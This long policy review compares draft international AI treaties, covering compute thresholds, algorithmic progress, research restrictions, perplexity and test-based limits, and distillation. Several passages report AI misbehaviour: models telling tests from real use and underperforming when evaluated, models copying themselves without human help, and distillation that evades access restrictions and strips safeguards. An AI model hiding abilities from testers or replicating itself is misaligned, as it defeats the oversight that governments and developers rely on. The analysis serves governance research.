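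The test ban is an imperfect comparison because a kiloton is a fixed measure of the explosion itself, whereas a computing operation is only an input that developers keep learning to do more with. Ship tonnage is a closer comparison, since naval designers could try to fit more fighting power into each ton. But they could hardly have made a ton three times as useful every year, as AI developers have roughly done with computation.

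### Other draft treaties

The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a similar ban in 2023. Their draft regulates AI systems that took more than 10²¹ FLOP to develop and prohibits those that took more than 10²⁴. It is stricter than MIRI's draft in that it also forbids anyone to possess or use a system above the higher limit. Many models now in everyday use would become illegal. That would deal with dangerous models that already exist, but countries would give up far more by joining the treaty, and governments would have to find and delete every copy of the banned models.

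*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several other proposals and finds little agreement on where to set compute thresholds. The policy researcher Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody train them above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI would start regulating at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a threshold that also takes account of a model's parameters and expected capabilities. The highest starting point in the review is 10,000 times the lowest, which suggests that the people drafting these proposals choose numbers more to suit the kind of treaty they want than to reflect evidence about danger.

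Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, a "conditional AI safety treaty", would leave the public institutes that test AI for governments to choose a compute threshold and revise it. Models above the threshold would need audits during development, and governments would have to pause any model that the institutes judged to pose an unacceptable risk. In MIRI's draft, by contrast, crossing the threshold breaks the treaty.

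This is more flexible and would spare large models that turn out to be harmless. But it relies on tests that can tell which models are dangerous, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Trust is also a problem, because an institute may get full access only to models made in its own country. China might then have to accept an American verdict on an American company's model, and the United States a Chinese verdict on a Chinese company's model.

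A third approach limits how fast AI runs as well as how much computation goes into it. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that computation is a good thing to control because authorities can count it and the hardware is scarce and hard to make. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would start by capping the total computation behind any output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed cap is roughly the full 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s.

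The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's and twice the largest training run in Epoch AI's data, so it would prohibit very little of what companies have already done. But the counting method is much stricter. It includes every computation that could have changed the output, so it adds up successive runs and the work of other models that helped. This would require a great deal of bookkeeping. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on text from another model would need to know how much computation went into both.

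| Draft | Duties begin at | Prohibition begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, including possession and use |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP in total, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A number for the institutes to set | No number; a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training |

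### How a fixed number loses its force

Algorithmic progress weakens every number in the table. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows a developer to build what would once have taken

10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP

Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 3 for g. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore achieve what used to take 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A country could fully comply with the treaty and still end up with models much more capable than those the drafters meant to prevent.

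MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. That left only a small margin. If training methods have become three times as efficient since then, training at the limit now achieves about as much as DeepSeek-V3's training did, and the margin has disappeared before anyone has signed the treaty.

The true rate may be much higher. According to Barnett, published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The top figure comes from Scher, the draft's lead author, who wrote a month after the draft was published that "catch-up" progress, meaning progress towards abilities somebody has already reached, might be that fast. It is hard to believe that such a rate could last long, but after a single year of it, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 6 × 10²⁵, making the limit sixty times weaker.

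Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body has time to react to steady improvement, but it might get very little warning of a jump like this.

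The hardware rule weakens at the same pace. If 16 H100s are the most anyone should have unmonitored today, and the equivalent number falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will be about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to worry about single chips, and eventually about home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

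The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft, governments would meet at least once a year to review it, and Heim and Koessler have suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. Under MIRI's draft, the Coalition Technical Body can change the thresholds, and the Director-General can do so immediately if waiting would be a security risk. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. Other countries would have to follow the thresholds without a vote on them.

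Requiring consensus could easily make the rules looser, although Scher and colleagues regard it as a protection against pressure to relax them. A limit that stays at 10²⁴ gets looser in effect every year, so a government that wants a looser limit only has to block a tighter one. Drafters could reverse the default and have the number fall by a factor of three each year unless both members agreed to keep it. But the ban would then reach 10²² in a little over four years, making a week of training on 16 H100s illegal.

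Lowering the limit also doesn't affect models that developers have already trained. Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn a better method once it is public.

### Whether computation is a good enough proxy

Some critics think that computation was never a good guide to risk. Scholefield and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), among other papers, for this view. These critics argue that scaling laws are observed patterns, not laws of nature, so a rule shouldn't rely on them too heavily. They would combine computation with other measures.

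The other measures also have problems. Scholefield and colleagues note that a model's design is hard to quantify, that there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and that developers can't easily predict capabilities. The number of parameters is easy to count, but it correlates with training computation, so it adds little. A combined threshold might still be better than a simple one, but it would give treaty parties more to argue about.

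Later critics such as Ansari have a stronger case because more AI progress now comes from post-training and inference. Scher and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that their plan depends on powerful AI continuing to need a lot of computation to train, and that "reasoning" models, which do better when they work on a problem for longer, are an early sign that this may be changing.

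Compute thresholds are usually defended as only a first filter. This defence works well for the conditional treaty, because if the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on an audit. It is weaker for models that the filter misses, because nobody examines them.

That defense doesn't work for MIRI's draft, which bans models based on training compute alone. Scher and colleagues can accept that the ban will stop many harmless models, since they think a dangerous one would be incomparably worse, but they have to rule out a dangerous model that takes less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This requires the relationship between computation and ability to stay roughly as it was in 2025, so they propose restricting the research that changes it.

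### Restricting research

MIRI's draft would restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The Coalition Technical Body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which may continue under supervision, and "prohibited" research. The draft would also ban funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it doesn't make AI more capable in general.

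In principle, this solves the problem of a fixed compute limit. If methods stop improving, training with 10²⁴ FLOP produces the same ability every year, and nobody has to keep lowering the limit. It also addresses the possibility that an entirely different approach to AI would need so little computation that no plausible threshold would catch it.

The idea has considerable drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues themselves call it "controversial and normally a bad idea". The draft would hold back cheaper training methods, which would help a hospital or a university for the same reason they would help somebody building a dangerous model. It would also hold back more efficient chips, which use less electricity.

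Governments would also track researchers' employment, interview them about their work, place auditors in some organisations and punish those who broke the rules. A government could misuse these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. That may be right if superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is far off or impossible would see little benefit in accepting the surveillance.

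Governments and scientists have restricted research before, though never as broadly as this. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. AI research would probably be harder to contain than nuclear weapons research or DNA experiments, because much of the knowledge is already public and small experiments need little equipment.

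Few people work at the frontier of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. Authorities could plausibly keep in touch with a group of that size, and rivals might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. The estimate is less reassuring for other approaches to AI, which might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

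Barnett describes several ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers might move to countries that are hard to monitor, and governments might refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. AI that can do AI research would be an even bigger problem, because inspectors can't use interviews and employment records to track the work of software. The draft lets people keep running existing models on the assumption, reasonable in August 2025, that those models couldn't do much to advance AI by themselves. Companies are now racing to automate their research. If the models the treaty leaves in use can find better training methods, inspectors would have to monitor what those models are doing as well as what people are training.

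Without research restrictions, the drafters would have to keep lowering the limit and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers, or the limit would gradually stop restricting much. Barnett thinks that a treaty meant to restrain AI for more than a few months would need at least some restrictions on research. That seems right for a ban like MIRI's, given the estimates of how fast methods improve. A treaty that only required reports and audits could work without research restrictions for longer, because an outdated threshold would then lead to a missed inspection rather than allow someone to build a superintelligence.

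## Limits stated as intelligence or ability

If a treaty limited AI ability itself, better training methods would let developers reach the limit with less computation but would not loosen it. Governments would not have to argue every year about lowering a computation threshold, but they would have to agree on how to define and measure ability, which has so far proved harder than counting operations.

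### Definitions of superintelligence

Superintelligence is the obvious thing to forbid, since it is the main danger the strictest draft treaties are meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues describe it in their introduction as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The treaty text in MIRI's draft defines it as an AI so far beyond human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

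An inspector could not test directly whether an AI system is able to destroy humanity, but could test for some of the abilities that would take, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or designing a pathogen. The inspector would then have to judge whether those abilities would together be enough, and honest inspectors from rival countries could easily disagree.

MIRI's draft hardly relies on its own definition, though, because inspectors only have to show that somebody broke the training limits. The definition mainly states the treaty's purpose. AI would also meet it too late for it to be a useful trigger, because Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate AI research. They think such AI might produce something far beyond human level within months or a few years.

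The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines superintelligence as AI that is "smarter than humans across the board" (reported in Bello 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*). An inspector could begin to apply this definition by listing tasks and comparing the system with people on each. But "across the board" would exclude a system that did better research than any scientist if it still lost to a ten-year-old at some kind of puzzle. A developer could leave such a weakness in place on purpose to stay outside the definition. Changing the wording to "most tasks" would fix this, but somebody would then have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

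The US executive order of 29 September 2026 has the easiest definition to apply. It defines "super intelligence" as the technologies and systems covered by the term "artificial intelligence". An inspector could classify almost any system correctly but would learn nothing about its capability, because a spam filter would probably qualify along with the most advanced models. Bello points out that if every AI system is already superintelligent, the word can't set a threshold for closer checks.

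The American definition of "super intelligence" could cause confusion in a negotiation, since the US government has been urging other governments to adopt the term. Under that definition, an article banning "super intelligence" would ban all AI. Drafters would have to redefine the term for the treaty or avoid it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive proposed

On 30 November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for limiting AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its two main principles are that these limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

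The essay doesn't give a number for any threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a little harsh because the second principle would put the burden of proof on the developer. But nobody could accuse a company of breaking either principle until someone decides where the thresholds are and what counts as sufficient.

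The phrase "relative to people" also doesn't specify whether the people may use AI. If they may, the limit rises whenever their tools improve, and might never stop any system. Without AI, people could already be behind in some fields and well ahead in others, so the same system could be both over and under the limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", which suggests that it won't overtake people in everything at once.

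Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, raises the more fundamental objection that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and notes that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found some 70 expert definitions, no two quite the same. A treaty could probably use Boring's definition, naming a test and a maximum score without settling what intelligence is. The limit's usefulness would then depend on whether scores on that test track the danger.

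Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced AI in general. The speed limit, the most specific of the five, would require a company that trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The clause, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

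This plan does include a number, but it measures time rather than ability, so only part of the plan is easy to check. An inspector could look up when training ended and search the company's records for any use of the model in research during the next 60 days. But the inspector couldn't look up whether the new model was significantly more capable than the old one. A company that improved its models in many small steps could argue that no single step was significant. Drafters could close this gap by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that completed a waiting period, so that small steps add up, and by specifying the tests and the size of the difference that triggers the wait.

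Even a strictly applied waiting period would probably delay advanced AI by only a few months. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement, however small, from January 2027. The wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) get a similar result in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they use the same forecasting model, so their result is not independent support. They explain that the delay is short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they have to wait for.

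Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped in an earlier essay that pacing might provide an extra year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. The experiment could still be useful, because it would show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research and prove that it did.

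### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's essay mentions perplexity as a possible measure for its thresholds, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of data, so how well the model predicts should be a good indicator of its intelligence. Pachocki suggests that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring what AI does.

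Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give a model the words "I really like", and look up the probability it assigns to the word that actually follows, say "chocolate". Do this for every token in a text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

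N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. This is the loss from the scaling laws. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

Because the formula uses natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of L means that the model gave the correct token an average probability of e^(−L). This is a geometric average, so a few very bad guesses lower it a lot. By Pachocki's figures, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, an average probability of 40 per cent. OpenAI's current models score below 0.8, or better than 45 per cent. Pachocki expects further changes in what models can do at about 0.68 to 0.7, or about 50 per cent. All these scores are for computer code that OpenAI kept out of the training data, and scores on ordinary prose would be different.

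Later improvements, such as going from 40 to 50 per cent, take much more computation. If the 2020 scaling law held for code and training methods did not improve, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.8 would take about 13 times the computation, and reducing it from 0.8 to 0.69 would multiply that by another 19.

That last condition gives perplexity an advantage over counting operations. When pre-training methods improve, the same computation gives a lower perplexity, so a limit on perplexity accounts for the improvement, unlike a limit on computation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a staff member of the evaluation nonprofit METR making this point in a personal capacity. Developers can also measure perplexity during training and could stop the run as it approached a limit.

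It is much less clear where the limit should be. Don't Worry About the Vase also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A limit of 0.7 would be a guess, like MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What perplexity misses

The biggest problem is that a model can become much more capable while its perplexity stays the same. Pachocki's figures are for the base model, before reinforcement learning trains it to work through a problem at length. That training and the extra reasoning at run time both add ability, but neither changes the base model's perplexity.

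Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit, of which this is the first. The table gives some figures from his reply, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with the average probabilities added. The last column is an index of general capability, where higher is better.

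| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A treaty that banned models below 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models improved enormously over those nearly three years. Perplexity has fallen a lot since GPT-5.3, so a perplexity limit would restrict more now than it would have in 2024.

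Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress such a limit would miss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts each model's score on a capability index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of the progress (range 35 to 75) would have continued under a fixed limit.

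Ivanov concludes that a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also applies to the leading closed models. The effect might be smaller, because these developers had no cap to work around, and one that did would presumably put more money into reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning. Kaplan worries about this too, because he thinks the added reinforcement learning could be more dangerous than the pre-training it replaced. Still, halving the speed of progress would be a substantial effect for a single rule, and more than the waiting period seems likely to achieve.

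Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either, partly because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0. The second looks worse, but both totals are 200, so the models predicted the passage equally well. Dividing each total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and Ivanov made this kind of correction.

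The choice of text also matters. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that recent models may do well on OpenAI's test because their developers train them on more code. This may not be a serious problem, since Ivanov's results were much the same for code, web pages and other text. An inspector could also bring text written after the model's training data ends, as Ivanov did, so that the model could not have memorised it.

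Developers might also make the figure look worse than it should. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could have any level of capability. Inspectors would notice this at once. Subtler changes to the training mix or the test format would be harder to spot, and they matter more under a ban than in research, where nobody gains from a bad score.

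Kaplan would use several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what people worry about, but each requires somebody to test a finished model or study how a company works, so the problems of testing apply.

### Tests as triggers

AI companies already use tests to decide when to take extra precautions. They publish capability thresholds, which usually describe something dangerous a model might be able to do, and test whether a new model can do it. The EU's code of practice for advanced models asks for risk tiers defined by capability, but each company sets its own tiers.

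Limits described in words can be hard to apply. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons applied to models that could "significantly help" certain groups to make and use them. As Bello recounts, the company acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to cover. In May it rewrote the threshold. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but if a state did the same under a treaty, its rivals would have good reason to suspect it of changing the rule to suit its own model.

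Outside testers don't always agree either. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves without human help, which many people regard as a red line. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none of them had crossed it. Governments could choose the laboratory likely to give the answer they wanted, so an agreement would have to specify the tasks, the tools the model may use and what counts as success.

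Tests also come too late to prevent a training run from starting. Testers can examine partly trained versions of a model, but these lack what the model will learn in post-training. By the time testers have final results, the weights exist and somebody could steal or copy them, so a ban can only restrict what people do with the model.

Amodei argued in June 2026 for mandatory testing modelled on aviation regulation. The comparison fits public releases fairly well, but it fits models used inside the company that built them less well, because an untested aircraft stays on the ground while an untested model may already be helping with research. Amodei's November plan would go further by letting the government block internal training and use as well as releases. Lifland supports this power but expects contested judgement calls, because no one can yet assess the risks well.

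The most serious weakness of tests is that they tend to understate ability. Testers have to draw out what a model can do, which is called elicitation, and they may use poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Users with months to experiment may later get much more out of the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's test results, calls the company's evaluations "a lower bound".

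A model may also perform below its ability when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they would have to keep doing so as models got better at telling the difference. Counting operations avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on whether the model can recognize a test.

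Chance can also misclassify models near the threshold. Suppose a rule applies to any model that completes at least half of 100 tasks. A model that completes 55 per cent of such tasks in the long run will still score below 50 about one time in seven. If its developer can run the test five times, with new tasks each time, and submit the lowest score, the chance of a score below 50 rises to about half. A rule should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

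Comparing AI with people is also difficult. METR gives models software tasks, records how long each task takes a human expert, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it estimated this length at about 17 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it didn't have enough long tasks. New ones are expensive to make. If 50 tasks each took an expert a month, one human attempt at each would take more than four years of work.

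A success rate of one half may also be the wrong standard. It is reasonable for tracking progress, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only one time in twenty. For an agreement about cyberattacks, the relevant measure would be the length of task the model can complete at that lower rate, which would be longer.

Human graders may not keep up. When OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model in October 2026, it told the website Retraction Watch that roughly half of the results were unconfirmed. Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check answers in. In fields such as strategy or persuasion, testers may have no good way to tell how far a system exceeds human ability.

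These errors mostly understate a model's ability, so a test is better at showing that a model is over a limit than that it is under one. A treaty could account for this by setting the trigger well below the ability it is meant to prevent, and by letting a high score add restrictions without letting a low score remove existing ones. Developers would complain, sometimes correctly, that this restricts safe models.

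Governments have begun to ask for triggers of this kind. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a call, led by Finland and Norway, for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello objects that states can't act together on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know when someone has crossed it. Knowing may be the harder part, because companies usually use their most capable models internally before outsiders know the models exist.

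## Copying and retraining: how capability passes to a model below the line

Training a model to a given level of ability costs much less once another model has reached it. A developer can use the stronger model's outputs as training data, retrain a model that someone else has paid to build, or enlarge a small model instead of training a large one from scratch. These methods change a model's parameters, so most rules treat them as training, but the computation they add is often far below any threshold.

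### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. To make a student good at mathematics, a developer collects many problems, runs the teacher on them, and discards the solutions that are wrong or badly written. The developer then trains the student to predict the remaining solutions token by token. If these include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, the student learns to produce similar reasoning before it answers.

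In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × Σₜ Σᵥ T(v, t) × ln S(v, t)

N is the number of tokens in the teacher's answers. T(v, t) is the probability the teacher assigns to token v at position t, and S(v, t) is the student's probability for the same token at that position. The inner sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

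The simpler version uses only the text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σₜ ln S(yₜ, t)

Here yₜ is the token that actually appears at position t. This is the log-perplexity formula again, applied to AI-generated text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" now usually means this version, and suggests that "synthetic data" would describe it better.

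The text contains less information than the probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "chocolate" a 60 per cent chance of coming next and "coffee" 30 per cent. An answer that uses "chocolate" shows the student only that "chocolate" came next. Over many answers, "coffee" turns up about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply, so the two losses agree on average. Consistent with this, *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* finds that matching probabilities works better when data is scarce, but that the advantage shrinks as the developer adds more data.

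Matching probabilities is also less practical. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and one byte for each probability, a trillion tokens of answers would need 128 petabytes of storage, so developers keep the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens at each position. Companies that sell access to their models generally don't give customers the full probabilities, so a competitor has to work from the text.

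A treaty that banned distillation outright would stop a lot of harmless work. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widely used in the post-training of 2026's leading models.

### What one distillation costs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a well-documented case of copying capability between models in January 2025, along with its reasoning model R1. It trained several smaller open-weight models, including one with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 answers, most of them from a version of R1.

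Assume that each answer is 10,000 tokens long and that the student sees it once. The training data is then 8 billion tokens, and the usual formula gives

6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The assumed answer length is probably a little high. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an Epoch AI estimate that R1's own fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens, which would be 8,000 per answer.

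A run of 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP is about 15 per cent of the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty begins monitoring. Training the student on the answers six times would still fall below that threshold. One pass would take about 27 hours on the 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared, and would cost around $1,100 at the prices Heim and Koessler use.

This counts only the last step and leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, generate its answers and pre-train the student. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) estimates that generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so generating 8 billion tokens of answers took about 2 × 37 billion × 8 billion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The student's developer, Alibaba, reported pre-training it on up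 to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Computation included | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student on the answers | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Generating the answers | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| Pre-training the student | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |

The same student model took 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP or about 4,000 times as much, depending on the counting rule. Even the largest total is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

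Generating the answers adds little here because the teacher is efficient. In general, if the teacher uses T parameters for each token and the student has S, then

generation ÷ training = (2 × T) ÷ (6 × S) = T ÷ (3 × S)

Generation therefore takes more compute than training once the teacher uses more than three times as many parameters as the student. A teacher that used a trillion parameters per token would need 1.6 × 10²² FLOP to produce the same 8 billion tokens, enough to cross MIRI's monitoring line by itself. Discarded answers would add to this total, since the teacher has to generate them too.

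Pre-training makes the biggest difference to the total, and whether it counts depends on the date of the agreement. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could pre-train this student after the agreement, because 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is over the limit. But people have already downloaded it, and for models that existed before the agreement, the draft counts only new training. So anyone could distil another model's abilities into it without telling the authorities.

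Counting the teacher's training, as Aguirre's proposal does, closes this gap but can also catch models that gained little from the teacher. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that counted towards every student, a small model that had learned only recipe formatting from the teacher would be over every threshold now in law. Dividing the teacher's computation among its students would be worse, because each would look less capable whenever somebody trained another one.

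### How much ability passes to the student

R1's students gained much of its capability. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 per cent and R1 scored 79.8 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the student scored 62.1 per cent and R1 scored 71.5 per cent. DeepSeek also trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, and it reached only 47 per cent on the AIME. Learning from a stronger model worked much better than learning by trial and error, and took less computing power.

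The comparison also holds for newer methods. In on-policy distillation, the student produces the answers and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reproduces a result from Alibaba's Qwen team in which the method matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests for a fraction of the cost.

Distillation has limits, though. R1's student still scored 7 to 9 points below its teacher, and smaller students did worse. *Distilled Pretraining* finds that models distilled during pre-training benefit much more from extra computation at run time but are worse at learning from examples in a prompt. A student that matches its teacher on a published test may therefore be weaker at unfamiliar tasks.

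CNAS sees a similar pattern in Chinese models generally, which come closer to American models on tests of science and programming than on abstract puzzles. CNAS acknowledges that this could be because distillation passes on some abilities better than others, or because Chinese companies have concentrated on the abilities that make money.

Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. *Distillation Scaling Laws* shows that a student model can sometimes beat its teacher, but a developer probably couldn't get far ahead of the best available model by copying it. Distillation is therefore a smaller problem than better training methods for a treaty meant to keep AI below some maximum level. It is a much bigger problem for a treaty meant to limit how many people have a dangerous ability, because one model above the line can pass that ability to many models below it.

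The teacher's safeguards don't necessarily pass to the student. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's protections against misuse are lost when another developer distils its Claude models. Anthropic also found in experiments that distillation can help a student reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the training data contains little about those subjects. If so, a company can't prevent this just by blocking dangerous questions, because general reasoning ability also carries over.

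### Distillation without permission

Companies with less computing power have a strong reason to distil the models of richer rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists distillation as one of three main ways they can compensate for having less. American companies say that Chinese companies have distilled their models on a huge scale, in breach of their terms of service. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

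The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. The numbers had risen again by September.

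| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
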